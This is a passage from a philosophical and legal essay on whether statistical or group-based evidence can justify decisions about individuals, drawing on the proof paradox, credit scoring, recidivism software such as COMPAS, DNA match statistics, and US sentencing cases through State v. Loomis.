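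Silva's solution requires a narrower kind of normic support, which comes from knowing about a *goal-directed disposition*, a tendency that something has when it works properly, as a heart tends to pump blood. People who are functioning properly tend to do what they have chosen to do. Silva describes a mother who has locked her car thousands of times and intends to keep doing so. Her child can reasonably conclude that the car is locked today, and if it isn't, there will be a reason, such as her being in a hurry. Eyewitness testimony also qualifies, because people are disposed to form true beliefs about what they see. Luis's family history doesn't qualify, because it shows at most that he was disposed to *become* a protester.

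This test gives plausible verdicts on all the gatecrashers, but it also counts a person's past conduct as evidence. Silva imagines a watch that disappears from a boutique on a day with only two customers, a serial boutique thief and someone known to be honest. The thief's record gives goal-directed support for the claim that he took it. Many legal codes would exclude the record, and Silva leaves that to the rules on admissibility. The test therefore can't by itself explain why courts are wary of convicting someone on the basis of his past conduct.

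### Knowledge, and the possibilities a court must exclude

Sarah Moss, another philosopher, argues that legal proof requires knowledge. Someone with a ticket in a big lottery doesn't know that it has lost, however small its chance of winning. She does know once she reads the winning number in a newspaper, even though newspapers sometimes print the wrong number. In the prison yard case, we likewise have only the odds, so we don't know that a particular prisoner is guilty. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Moss holds that knowing a claim requires ruling out the relevant possibilities in which it is false.

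Moss also relies on a moral norm that she calls the *rule of consideration*. Under this norm, anyone forming an opinion about a person ought, in many situations, to keep in mind that he may be an exception to the generalization. If a court has to consider that possibility and can't rule it out, it doesn't know that he is guilty. Smartt (2020), in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration*, argues that Moss's account depends crucially on this norm and should be rejected. If Smartt is right that the account depends on the norm, the problem with the statistics is at least partly moral, and a defender of Moss has to show that people are obliged to consider exceptions.

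A simpler objection is that nobody can know something false, so a jury that convicts an innocent man on overwhelming testimony has failed to meet a standard of knowledge, even if no jury could have done better. A court might need only very good evidence rather than knowledge.

In *The Reasonable and the Relevant*, Gardiner explains proof by the possibilities of error that the evidence must address, without requiring knowledge. A father at the zoo can tell his daughter that there is a zebra in the pen without checking for a cleverly disguised mule. But he must be able to tell a zebra from an okapi, since zoos keep okapis. Gardiner pictures the legal standards as three circles of possibilities. The smallest contains the least far-fetched ways the claim could be false, and the evidence in an ordinary civil case has to address only those. The circle is wider for "clear and convincing evidence"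 and widest for proof beyond reasonable doubt. The possibility that the defendant was the one prisoner who refused isn't far-fetched, and the 96% figure doesn't help to exclude it.

Gardiner's approach can explain why more evidence sometimes improves a case without raising the probability. For example, an election-night forecast that gives a party a 65% chance based on exit polls and early results is better supported than a 75% forecast based on that morning's surveys. However, it is hard to decide which possibilities are relevant. If a witness is wrong 15% of the time, misidentification seems an ordinary possibility. The account needs a reason to ignore that possibility, and the reason can't simply assume that testimony is acceptable evidence and frequencies aren't.

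Bolinger looks instead at when it is rational to *settle* a question, which means treating an answer as true and no longer looking for evidence. This is rational only if more evidence is unlikely to change one's confidence much and the remaining doubt makes no difference to what one should do. Relying on statistics creates new risks for everybody in the group, which raises the stakes of an error, while evidence that traces back to a person's voluntary conduct can lower those stakes. On this view group statistics are real evidence, but a court needs a lot more of it. The argument probably has to rest mainly on the stakes, because a clear photograph of the yard could overturn the witness's 85% as easily as the 95%.

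### Whether the reluctance is a mistake

*Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues that statistics should be enough on their own for a criminal conviction or a civil judgment. In *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, Shaviro considers whether cases that rest on statistics differ from those that rest on witnesses only in how visible the risk of error is. The risk in Nesson's prison yard example is visibly 4%, while nobody can put an exact figure on the risk with most witnesses. Shaviro doubts that this difference could support a strong moral distinction, but admits that the intuition that there is one persists.

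Allen and Smiciklas (2022), in *The Law's Aversion to Naked Statistics and Other Mistakes*, deny that American law has this aversion. They say that reliable statistics are admissible and can support a verdict alone. One of their examples is a 2014 decision in which the highest court of Massachusetts called fingerprint identification "necessarily probabilistic" and held it sufficient for a conviction. They blame the contrary belief partly on weird hypothetical cases. The blue bus hypothetical comes from a 1945 Massachusetts case, *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, which the injured woman lost. Her evidence was that the defendant held the only franchise for a bus line on that street and, as Thomson notes, she offered no percentages.

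Ignoring frequencies also leads to errors. Suppose 25% of a town's taxis are red and the rest are green, and a witness who gets the colour right 70% of the time says that a red one caused an accident. In 1,000 such accidents, she would correctly report red in 175 of the 250 involving red taxis and wrongly report red in 225 of the 750 involving green ones. Only 175 of her 400 reports of red, or 44%, would be correct. A court that looked only at her reliability would therefore find against the red taxi company when it was probably innocent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) calls this error the base rate fallacy.

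This argument strongly supports admitting statistics alongside other evidence, but it gives less support for deciding a case on a frequency alone, because here the witness provides the link to this particular accident.

### Recidivism scores and DNA matches

In *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023) apply Smith's test to two programs used in American criminal cases. COMPAS, the program at issue in *State v. Loomis*, uses 137 items of information about an offender to estimate the risk of reoffending. TrueAllele estimates how strongly DNA from a crime scene points to a suspect. Both programs use statistics, but Schmidt and colleagues argue that only TrueAllele can produce individualized evidence.

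A high COMPAS score puts an offender in a group whose members often reoffend. If he then stays out of trouble, that needs no explanation, because some members of the group always do. Schmidt and colleagues contrast the score with a report from the offender's mother that he has been taking harder drugs for years and getting into more and more conflict with the law. If he suddenly stopped, people would want to know why, and might learn that he had found religion or a steadying relationship. Because such a change would need explaining, her report gives normic support, which the score doesn't provide. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that a court shouldn't base a severe sentence on such a score alone, but they don't claim that software could never make an individualized prediction.

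The contrast isn't as clean as they suggest. The mother's report is alarming partly because people in that kind of decline often do reoffend, which is another generalization. A criminal file could show the same decline as a series of increasingly serious arrests, and it's not obvious why that series should stop being evidence about him once a program has processed it. Perhaps the best answer is that the final score hides the decline, since people with very different histories can get the same score.

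Schmidt and colleagues discuss the case of Martell Chubbs, whom police arrested in 2012 for a 1977 murder. A database search had matched him to DNA from the scene, and nothing else connected him to the crime. The TrueAllele software calculated that a match was 1.62 quintillion times as likely if the DNA was his as if an unrelated Black person had left it. Treating such a ratio as the odds of guilt is a mistake known as the prosecutor's fallacy, because it ignores how likely the suspect was to be the source before the match. Schmidt and colleagues start from the roughly 800,000 Black men in California in 1977, which puts the odds before the match at one to 800,000. Multiplying by TrueAllele's ratio gives odds of about two trillion to one that the DNA came from Chubbs.

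Smith thinks that even this kind of evidence fails his test, because wildly improbable coincidences do occasionally happen and need no special explanation. Schmidt and colleagues reply that the match does need explaining. If Chubbs left the DNA, a single chain of events accounts for everything. Otherwise, a second man must have had the same profile, and the match with Chubbs was an enormous coincidence. They argue that when a claim is the best explanation of some evidence, it would be less normal to have that evidence if the claim were false, so the match gives normic support after all. Similarly, they argue that if a woman won a hundred-ticket lottery fifty years in a row, anyone would be justified in believing that somebody had rigged it.

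The argument works only for extreme coincidences. If the probability that the DNA came from the suspect were 95%, Schmidt and colleagues would call the match bare statistical evidence, since it wouldn't be very surprising if someone else matched too. They give no cut-off and say it may vary with the case. Relying on a cut-off is awkward because Smith offered normic support as an alternative to probability thresholds. They reply that probabilities can affect which explanation is best, even though the test doesn't measure probability.

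The accuracy of the number also matters. The first laboratory to analyse the DNA put the chance of a random match at one in 10,000. At that rate, about 80 of the 800,000 men would match by chance, and the probability that the DNA came from Chubbs would be only about 1.2%. Schmidt and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that TrueAllele's ratio is correct, but add that the company's method is a trade secret, which makes it hard for a defendant to challenge.

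### A score built from someone's own payments

Credit scores are a mixed case, because they usually draw on the applicant's own conduct as well as other people's. Suppose Rosa and Ben also apply to Paul's lender, which now has a fuller model, and both get a 60% risk of default. Rosa's figure is high because she missed nine of her last twelve card payments. Ben has almost no credit history, and his figure comes from the default rate in his postcode.

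The lender doesn't have to prove that either of them will default. It only has to decide whether to take the risk, and it would refuse them at a much lower figure. But the tests can still show whether its evidence is about the applicant:

| Test | Rosa's missed payments | Ben's postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Causal connection | Passes if the cause persists | Usually fails |
| Sensitivity | Depends on how one reads the test | Fails |
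| Normic support | The record passes, but the score may not | Fails |
| Goal-directed support | Passes only if she chose not to pay | Fails |
| Knowledge that the applicant will default | Fails | Fails |
| Relevant alternatives | Fails until someone asks why she missed them | Fails |

On Thomson's test, Rosa's missed payments count if they share a cause with a future default, such as an income that doesn't cover her bills. If she missed them because she was in hospital and has since gone back to work, they no longer share a cause with a future default, but her file would look the same in both cases.

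Sensitivity is hard to apply to predictions. Rosa's record already exists, and nothing she does in the next three years can change it. A strict reading of the test would exclude all evidence about the future, including the mother's report about her son. Schmidt and colleagues sketch a looser reading, in which the lender asks whether someone who was going to repay would have had this record. Rosa's missed payments probably pass this version, but Ben's postcode doesn't.

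Rosa's record passes the normic test, but her score does not. If she paid every instalment after a year like that, most people would ask what had changed. But four in ten applicants with a 60% score repay, and no one needs a special explanation when they do. When the lender reduces her history to a number she shares with Ben, it discards the evidence that was specifically about her.

Silva's test has the odd consequence that payment history is often better evidence for granting a loan than for refusing one. Years of punctual payments show someone carrying out an intention, as the mother's locked car does. Missed payments often show only that someone ran out of money, which isn't a choice. Silva also cautions that past behaviour may have been coerced or happened in highly unusual circumstances.

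The knowledge and relevant-alternatives tests are stricter. At 60%, the lender doesn't know that Rosa will default. Moss allows that people can know probabilities, so the lender might know that default is *likely*, but it would still have to consider whether Rosa is an exception. Hospital stays, bank errors and disputed bills are ordinary explanations for missed payments, and the score doesn't rule out any of them. On Bolinger's account, it is also too early to settle the question, because one phone call could change the 60% estimate substantially, even though Rosa's own conduct may lower the stakes.

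In the usual case, all the tests count against relying on Ben's postcode. They give different results for Rosa, and most of the difference depends on why she missed the payments, which the lender could find out by asking her.

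## Whether an accurate generalization can still wrong a person

Suppose the lender tests its 60% default rate for Ben's postcode on fresh data, and the rate proves accurate. Ben still thinks the lender has wronged him. He has never defaulted, and the lender is refusing him because of what his neighbours did. People who make this complaint often say they have a right to be treated as individuals.

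In an example from *Differences that make a difference*, an ambitious young woman who has never considered leaving a job to raise children tells a prospective employer, "Don't judge me by my group!" The employer's figures about women in general may be correct, in which case she needs a reason why even accurate figures aren't enough to judge her by.

Schauer doubts that an accurate generalization can wrong a person, because all judgment generalizes. Even a loan officer who trusts Joan because her order book is full is relying on a generalization. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, quotes Schauer's remark that the case against statistically sound generalizations "may not even be plausible".

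One of Beeghly's own examples supports Schauer. A five-year-old who has lost her mother in a grocery store sees someone in a uniform and expects him to help. She judges him by the group he seems to belong to and isn't interested in anything else about him. She clearly doesn't wrong him, so judging someone this way can't be wrong in itself.

But Beeghly also gives an example in which judging people by a generalization does wrong them. In 1965 the managers of Dewey's, a Philadelphia lunch counter, told staff not to serve young troublemakers, and the staff took this to mean anyone who looked gay. Protesters replied that Dewey's should judge customers by how they behaved. Even if gay teenagers had been rowdier on average, the staff would still have wronged the quiet ones. A good account of the right has to explain why the lunch counter's conduct was wrong and the child's was excusable.

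### Using all the available information

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed in 2011 that we treat someone as an individual if, and only if, our treatment takes account of all relevant information reasonably available to us, statistical or otherwise. The child passes this test, since she has only the uniform to go on. An employee at Dewey's fails it if he could easily have watched how a customer behaved but didn't. Ben's lender fails if it could have asked for his rent receipts but didn't. If Ben has no receipts or other information that bears on the loan, the lender passes.

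Beeghly tests this definition on a bigot who rides a bus past the protest at Dewey's and thinks of the protesters as degenerates. He grew up in a closed sect that kept outside information from him, and he can't get off the bus to talk to anyone. His sheltered life makes the definition easier to meet, because it leaves him less information to consider. He has used all the information reasonably available to him, so by this definition he treats the protesters as individuals.

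Beeghly also points out that the definition applies to objects. Someone who misjudges a cup in her cupboard by ignoring relevant information has failed to treat it as an individual, but she hasn't wronged it. The definition therefore doesn't explain why we owe people more careful judgment than we owe cups.

"All relevant information" includes statistics, which leads to another awkward result for scoring systems. A lender might leave postcodes out of its formula because it thinks they are unfair to people in poor areas. It would then be ignoring relevant information it already has, and so treating Ben less as an individual than a lender that uses his postcode. This may not trouble Lippert-Rasmussen, who, as Beeghly notes, explains wrongful discrimination by the harm it does and doesn't think that failing to treat someone as an individual is inherently wrong.

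### Giving weight to people's own choices

Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, agrees that the requirement to treat people as individuals doesn't rule out generalizing, but bases that requirement on respect for autonomy. Beeghly quotes a later version of this account with two conditions. The character condition requires anyone judging a person to give reasonable weight to relevant, reasonably available evidence of how she has used her autonomy to shape her life. The agency condition requires that judgments about her choices not disparage her capacity to make them.

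Suppose a guest at a party believes biology compels women to love babies, and so predicts that a woman there will pick one up. This prediction violates the agency condition because it treats her as having no choice. Beeghly thinks a guest who makes the same prediction only because women tend to love babies does not violate the condition. A credit score is also a probability, so it will rarely violate the condition.

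The character condition requires more of a lender. If Ben has little credit history because he saves up before he buys anything, and his bank statements show this, the lender has to give that some weight. If no such evidence is available, the lender can refuse him because of his postcode. The bigot on the bus passes this condition for the same reason he passed Lippert-Rasmussen's test. He may also pass the agency condition, since he thinks the protesters are capable of choosing and have chosen badly.

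A different problem arises for people who lack autonomy. *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, by Munch and Knudsen, gives the example of Mohsen, whose opioid addiction has left him unable to act autonomously. He applies for a job at a grocery store, and the manager rejects him because she has often seen him behaving erratically. She seems to be treating him as an individual, but she would have failed to do so if she had rejected him because of a racial stereotype. Disrespect for his autonomy can't explain the difference, because he has none in either case.

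### The admissions officer and the name on the CV

Lauritz Aastrup Munch and Nicolai Knudsen, philosophers at Aarhus University, build their own account around a college application. Parker, the head of admissions, sees from Muhammad's name that he probably belongs to a racial group with a higher crime rate, and throws his CV away. Munch and Knudsen think Parker is mistaken about Muhammad's *agency*, his capacity to bring things about through his own beliefs, desires and intentions. Mohsen still has agency, because it requires less than autonomy does.

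Munch and Knudsen compare Parker with a father who rushes his sick son into an emergency room and grabs the first person in a white coat. The father is also relying on a stereotype, but the coat is evidence of what its wearer is likely to do, because being a doctor leads people both to wear white coats and to treat sick children. Belonging to a racial group doesn't by itself explain why anyone commits a crime.

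On this account, people can also go wrong by ignoring groups. Suppose a college teaches collaboratively and requires students to apply in pairs. Parker grades each CV separately and doesn't read the letters the pairs wrote together. The applicants can hardly complain that he didn't treat them as individuals, but he has overlooked what they would do as a pair.

Munch and Knudsen conclude that failing to treat someone as an individual is primarily an epistemic failure, because it means trying to predict what the person will do from evidence that can't settle the question. If Muhammad predicted from crime statistics alone that he would become a criminal, he would be making Parker's mistake about himself, but it isn't clear that he would be wronging anyone. When there is a moral wrong, it comes from something more, such as unfairness or disregard for the person's autonomy.

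This is a plausible diagnosis of Parker, but it gives Ben's lender a possible defence. People often default because they fall ill or lose their jobs, and neither is a choice. The lender could say that it only wants to know whether the loan will be repaid, and that a postcode is decent evidence of that. Ben would then have to say what else is wrong with using it. Beeghly reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, that the complaint about individuality always depends on some deeper ethical objection and covers only some cases of wrongful stereotyping.

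### Burdens that people can foresee and avoid

In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, Renée Jorgensen argues that the deeper objection concerns fairness. (Jorgensen previously published as Bolinger, the name on the account of when it is rational to settle a question.) Jorgensen first rejects some more obvious readings of the right. It can't be a right to tailored treatment, since an algorithm with many inputs can tailor a sentence more finely than broad sentencing categories do. A right to be presumed law-abiding is closer, but a convicted offender has lost that presumption and can still object to a longer sentence based on what other people did.

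Jorgensen proposes that the right is a claim to a fair distribution of the benefits and burdens of public law. If some members of a group break the law, that doesn't weaken the other members' claims against bearing extra costs. Nor can the police justify repeatedly stopping an innocent man by telling him that crime in the city has fallen, unless he gets an equally weighty benefit himself. For a factor to serve as a predictor in criminal law, it must meet at least three conditions:

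1. Control: people can deliberately change or avoid it.
2. Transparency: people know that the authorities use it, and understand how well enough to criticize it.
3. Burdens: any extra burdens that people can't avoid are outweighed by benefits to those same people.

Living in a high-crime neighbourhood fails the control condition because many residents have little real chance of leaving, while buying large quantities of ammonium nitrate fertilizer, which can be used to make bombs, meets the condition.

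Criminals may try to game any predictor the police publish, but Jorgensen argues that this does harm only when people can easily change the predictor without changing the conduct behind it. Students who cram for the law school admission test, for instance, also get better at the reasoning that law schools want. If a predictor has so little to do with crime that offenders can easily sidestep it, the state has a poor case for secretly using it to burden people.

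Another worry is that the best algorithms are too complicated to be transparent. Jorgensen doubts that complexity gains much here. Despite its many inputs, COMPAS is accurate about 68% of the time, and a simple formula using seven features does about as well. Machine learning that finds surprising correlations also comes close to retroactive law, since it can give criminal significance to a harmless fact about people after it is already true of them.

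Under these conditions, Jorgensen rules out age, gender and race because people can't avoid them, and neighbourhood, income, education and previous police contact because using them would further burden people who are already victims of injustice.

Age is a difficult case because, if prisoners over 60 rarely reoffend, a parole board that ignores age will keep some harmless old men locked up. Jorgensen is wary even of using low scores to release people, because the benefit goes to those without the markers of disadvantage, and the public may lose interest in reform once only marginalized people suffer the worst harms. This is a serious argument against using neighbourhood, but a much weaker one against using age, since most young people eventually become old.

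Jorgensen thinks predictive tools are most promising for white-collar crimes such as fraud and wage theft, which have many victims per offence and are mostly committed by well-off people. Because extra scrutiny is little more than a hassle for them, Jorgensen thinks the case against secret predictors is far weaker here. But an innocent accountant may still object to being singled out by a secret formula.

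Jorgensen designed the conditions for the state, which can imprison people, but allows that the interest behind the right may matter outside the law too. If it does, Ben has a better complaint than Rosa, because he can't do much about his neighbours, whereas people can usually avoid missing payments.

### Punishing only the deserving

In the 2025 conference paper *Beyond "Fairness"*, Sabera argues that fair distribution is too weak a standard for punishment. Sabera starts from Eidelson's account and concludes that treating people as individuals in criminal law means punishing them only for their own actions. That calls for *negative retributivism*, the theory that the state may punish only the guilty, and never more than they deserve.

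Suppose two burglars commit identical offences and have identical records. One gets three years, which is what the burglary deserves. The other gets four because people with his background reoffend more often, so he serves the fourth year for something other people did.

In Sabera's view, replacing his background with a factor he could control wouldn't help, because Jorgensen's control condition already assumes that the state may add punishment based on a prediction. Controllable factors are also hard to separate from uncontrollable ones. For example, COMPAS includes a question about how often people feel discouraged, and systemic bias gives people from marginalized communities more reason to feel that way.

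The desert objection is convincing about the fourth year, but it is weaker against leniency. If burglary deserved four years, a judge who gave the low-risk burglar three would punish neither man more than he deserved. The other burglar could still object to serving longer for the same crime, but that sounds more like Jorgensen's complaint about unfair burdens than a complaint about desert.

Sabera also objects to Jorgensen's exception for white-collar crime. Worse crimes should get harsher punishments, and a state that used predictions against fraudsters but not against killers could punish fraud more harshly than killing. The objection applies only where the predictions lengthen sentences, because an audit isn't a punishment.

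Many legal systems detain people considered dangerous, and Sabera discusses whether anyone who accepts this must also accept predictive punishment. Sabera would allow detention in rare cases of grave danger, if the suspicion rests on the person's own actions, on the ground that "posing grave harm can be seen as a form of desert". This stretches the idea of desert, because someone with a deadly infection can pose grave harm without deserving anything. If a government may quarantine him, the reason must be something other than desert. The theory is much more useful for limiting punishment than for deciding when the state may detain someone for other people's safety.

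Sabera would still let governments use algorithms to look for the causes of crime and to design long-term policies on education or poverty. Those policies would have to respect individual rights, and no one would receive a sentence because of a score.

### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan argue that people have a right to be an exception to a data-driven rule. Under this right, before an institution relies on a score to make a decision that would harm someone, it must take enough care to rule out that she is an exception, rather than presume that the rule fits her. It must also be more confident when the harm is worse.

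How confident it can be depends partly on *individualization*, which is how much relevant information about her the rule takes into account. It also depends on the uncertainty that remains. Some of this uncertainty is *epistemic*, which means it comes from a lack of knowledge. The lender doesn't know about Paul's settlement, but it could ask. The rest is *aleatoric*, which means no information available today could remove it. For example, nobody can know now whether an event that hasn't happened yet will bankrupt Paul's employer in two years.

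Cen and Raghavan's most extreme example is a decision about whether to confine a newborn baby for life, based on a prediction of whether it will ever commit murder. Individualizing the prediction further, even with every fact available at birth, wouldn't justify confinement, because so much of what will shape the child's life is unknowable.

Another of their examples is a rule that decides by flipping a coin. A judge who sentenced people by it would violate their right to be an exception, even when the coin gave the right answer. A careful decision-maker can also make a mistake without violating the right. This matters in practice because many people can never prove a mistake. A defendant denied bail can't show that she would have turned up for trial.

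Cen and Raghavan don't give a formula for weighing harm, but the lender's calculation can be extended to include it. The 10% limit counts only the lender's money, with a bad loan costing nine times what a good one earns. Suppose the lender also counted the harm to a good borrower of being refused, and put this at five times what a good loan earns. Refusing a good borrower would then count as a loss of six times what a good loan earns, instead of one. With a default risk of *p*, refusal would make sense only if 9*p* were greater than 6(1 − *p*), which means a risk above 40%. Joan and Paul, whose risk is put at 12%, would get their loans, and Ben, at 60%, would still be refused. The lender would still be assuming that 12% is the right figure for Joan, with almost no evidence for it.

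Under the proposal, an institution would have to assess the possible harm before using a rule, justify how individualized the rule is, and show that the decision takes proper account of uncertainty. Someone who thought the institution had failed to do this could challenge the decision in three stages, which Cen and Raghavan adapt from American employment discrimination law. She would first have to show that the institution had not met one of these requirements. The institution could answer that doing better would have taken significant resources or done disproportionate harm to others. She could then reply by describing a better procedure that would do neither.

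Cen and Raghavan say this shifts the burden of proof towards the institution. At present, a company can point to its system's average accuracy, and the person has to explain why an average shouldn't decide her case. Under the right they propose, when the stakes are high, the institution must presume that the rule doesn't fit her until it has good reason to think otherwise. But the shift is smaller than it sounds, because in the three-stage procedure she still has to make the first showing, which she could do only if the institution had to hand over its earlier assessment.

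Cen and Raghavan recommend erring on the side of less harm when uncertainty is too high. That is clear enough for the newborn but less clear for a parole board, where keeping a prisoner may harm him and releasing him may harm somebody else. The second stage of the procedure covers harm to other people, but the proposal includes no way to compare it with harm to the person being judged.

There is good reason to worry more about algorithms than about people, even though people also generalize. If one employer underrates an applicant, the next may see her merits, because human employers make different mistakes. But if all employers use the same hiring algorithm, they may all reject her.

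### A sceptic about exceptions

Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, thinks the idea behind these arguments is less decisive than it seems. The idea, which Chiao calls the Powerful Intuition, is that proving something about many people who resemble you is very different from proving it about you. Chiao counters with the more modest claim that accuracy always counts in favour of a way of deciding cases, although other values may outweigh it.

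Chiao compares two bail hearings. In one, a judge defers to an algorithm that weighs the defendant's age, sex and charge. In the other, a judge considers the defendant's demeanour, criminal record, job and drug problems. The second judge also relies on generalizations, for instance about what drug users tend to do, even though that hearing feels more individual. The main difference is that researchers have tested the algorithm's generalizations, while the judge's come from personal experience. Because a bail hearing is about risk, a probability is the right kind of answer.

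Chiao also doubts that the type of evidence changes how badly a mistake wrongs someone. An innocent man who spends years in prison is no worse off because the court relied on a reliable statistic instead of a mistaken eyewitness, and it would be odd if his compensation depended on which it was. (The proof paradox shows that many people do care about the type of evidence, but Chiao warns against drawing general lessons from such artificial cases.)

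Courts must also treat like cases alike. To do that, a judge has to pick out a few features that matter and ignore the rest, much as a statistical model does. If she gave weight to everything unique about each defendant, she could never follow a precedent.

These arguments work well against a complete ban on deciding by statistics, but they are weaker against Jorgensen, who doesn't propose one. The most accurate system available could still concentrate its mistakes on innocent people from a few poor streets. Those people could accept everything Chiao says about accuracy and still ask why the mistakes should fall mostly on them.

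### What people object to when a computer scores someone

Binns (2018), in *Imagining Data, Between Laplace's Demon and the Rule of Succession*, suggests that one reason people dislike these systems is that the next person might behave differently, even if everyone else with the same features has behaved in a certain way. Some of the data needed to catch such exceptions may never exist, which is Binns's answer to supporters of the systems, who tend to say that more data would catch them. A parole board has no records of how high-risk prisoners would have behaved if it had released them, and Ben's lender can't learn how the people it refused would have repaid.

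In the interviews by Binns and colleagues, participants objected to some kinds of inference more than others. Some were more comfortable with judging a person by their own past. One accepted the refusal of an applicant with existing debts because he had "proven not to be able to pay it back". Participants were more critical when the reasons lay outside a person's control. One said, "You don't choose where you're born." Another approved of an explanation that told a refused applicant how much more income he would have needed.

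Several participants thought the computer didn't know enough. "If you just ask them more questions you could find out they're fine," one said. Together, the participants arrived at ideas similar to Jorgensen's control condition and Lippert-Rasmussen's demand for information.

The researchers also tested airline cases, in which a computer chose which passengers to move off an overbooked flight. Almost all the interviewees thought these cases so unfair that the researchers dropped them from the later online experiments. Those two experiments, with 325 and 65 participants, compared ways of explaining a decision. The style of explanation mattered mainly when participants saw several styles for the same case. How just a decision seems therefore depends partly on what people can compare it with, even when the decision stays the same.

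That is a reason not to judge right and wrong by such reactions. If a survey in 1965 had found that most of Dewey's customers approved of turning gay teenagers away, the policy would have been no better. Attitudes can still show what people are complaining about and whether they will trust an institution that uses scores. A lender that learns that applicants mainly resent not being asked about their circumstances can start asking.

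### Which objections apply to which decisions

Ben's complaint would be much more serious if he were facing prison, and would hardly make sense if a doctor were using his postcode to work out whether he had been exposed to lead. The table applies the objections to five kinds of decision. The entries based on Jorgensen's conditions are more tentative after the first two rows, because they extend those conditions beyond criminal law by analogy.

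| Decision | It ignores available information | It disregards the person's own choices | It distributes burdens unfairly | It goes beyond what the person deserves | The person may be an exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies to any punishment added because of a prediction | Applies, with a very high standard of confidence |
| Detaining | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies if detention is really punishment | Applies, but release may harm others |
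| Allocating a scarce benefit, such as a college place | Applies | Applies if the choice depends on predicted conduct | May apply if applicants can't change the criteria | Applies only if the benefit is a reward | Applies, but someone has to miss out |
| Pricing risk, as in insurance | Applies if better information is cheap to get | Applies to careless driving, but not to flooding | May apply, especially to prices based on neighbourhood | Doesn't apply | Weak for optional cover, stronger for essentials |
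| Diagnosing | Applies strongly | Rarely applies | Rarely applies, since the patient usually benefits | Doesn't apply | Depends on the risks of treating and of waiting |

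## Legal limits on deciding by group averages

A lawyer could do little for Ben if his only complaint were that the lender had generalized about him. No general rule of American or European law forbids judging one person by what is usually true of others, and many ordinary laws rely on such generalizations. A minimum driving age, for example, bars some fifteen-year-olds who would drive carefully. The law does limit generalizing in particular decisions, such as sentencing someone to death, and generalizing from particular traits, such as sex. A few newer rules for health insurers and the police cover computer predictions.

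The US Constitution guarantees everyone the equal protection of the laws, but a government can usually sort people by any trait if the sorting is rationally related to a legitimate aim. Courts generally apply only this lenient test to age, according to CALI's *Nonracial Classifications and Equal Protection*, a chapter of an open casebook. Dallas, for instance, could restrict a class of dance halls to people aged 14 to 18. Courts are stricter about sex and strictest about race. Casebriefs' *New York City Transit Authority v. Beazer* summarizes a 1979 case in which the Supreme Court let an employer refuse to hire anyone who used methadone, a treatment for heroin addiction. The Court reasoned that the policy didn't single out people with an unpopular trait. That reasoning is strange, since heroin addiction is an unpopular trait, and the ruling suggests how broad a generalization the Constitution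 tolerates.

### Sentencing

People facing execution have the firmest legal right to an individual decision. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976) concerned four men who robbed a convenience store. One of them shot and killed the cashier while James Woodson waited in the car. According to the prosecution's own evidence, Woodson had been drinking heavily, and another robber had hit him in the face and threatened to kill him to make him come along. The man who carried the money out of the store pleaded guilty to lesser offences and went to prison. Woodson insisted he was innocent and went to trial. The jury convicted him of first-degree murder, which carried a mandatory death sentence under state law.

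The Court struck the law down. Three justices gave the main reasons, and two others voted with them because they thought the death penalty was always unconstitutional. American states had been moving away from automatic death sentences since 1838, and juries had often refused to convict when they thought the punishment was too harsh. A mandatory law let juries keep doing this without standards to guide them. It also ignored each offender's character and circumstances, and so treated people as "members of a faceless, undifferentiated mass".

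North Carolina's law involved no statistics, but it grouped people by their crime and let courts consider nothing else about them. The law in *Lockett v. Ohio* (1978), a U.S. Supreme Court case, let courts consider slightly more. On the state's account, Sandra Lockett, 21, waited in a car while three men robbed a pawnshop. Nobody had planned to kill the owner, but he grabbed one robber's gun and it went off with the robber's finger on the trigger. That robber testified against Lockett and avoided the death penalty.

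Ohio law required the judge to sentence Lockett to death unless the victim had helped bring about the crime, she had acted under duress or strong provocation, or the crime was mainly the product of psychosis or mental deficiency. Her age, her minor part in the killing and a psychologist's favourable view of her chances of rehabilitation generally couldn't count in their own right. The judge said he had no alternative, whether he liked the law or not.

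Four U.S. Supreme Court justices concluded that, in nearly all capital cases, a defendant must be able to offer any aspect of her character, her record or the crime as a reason for a lesser sentence. In 1982 a majority of the Court applied this rule in *Eddings v. Oklahoma*, where a judge had refused to consider the defendant's unhappy upbringing.

Ohio's law was rather like the lender's application form. It recognized only three mitigating factors, and Lockett's best arguments fitted none of them, just as Paul's settlement fitted no box on the form. The Court ruled that she must be allowed to raise other facts, but it didn't object to prediction as such. In 1976 it had upheld a Texas law that required juries to decide whether the defendant would probably commit more violence, after the state's highest criminal court interpreted that question broadly enough to allow mitigating evidence.

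Both opinions confine the constitutional right to individualized sentencing to capital cases. In other cases, according to the *Woodson* opinion, such sentencing generally reflects "simply enlightened policy", and *Lockett* took no position on mandatory prison terms. The justices reasoned that death is final, whereas parole and other measures can soften a prison sentence. That is a good reason to take extra care over executions, but a weaker one for having no such right in other cases, since nobody can give back years already served.

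Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting in *Woodson*, found the result arbitrary because the Court had overturned a death sentence in North Carolina but would uphold the same sentence for an identical man convicted on identical evidence in Florida, Georgia or Texas. He was right that this could happen, because the defendant is guaranteed that someone will consider his circumstances, but a jury can consider them all and still choose death.

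Courts use risk scores where this protection is weaker. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), decided by the Supreme Court of Wisconsin, Loomis had pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors also believed he had been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The COMPAS risk assessment rated him high-risk on all three scales, which cover pretrial risk, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

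Loomis argued that the score had violated his right to due process, meaning fair legal procedure, in three ways. The supreme court rejected all three arguments:

- **Secrecy.** The company behind COMPAS treats its weights as a trade secret, so Loomis couldn't check the calculation. The court answered that he could check the 21 questions and answers in his report, such as the one recording 12 earlier arrests. That lets a defendant correct a wrong fact, but he still can't dispute how much each fact counted.
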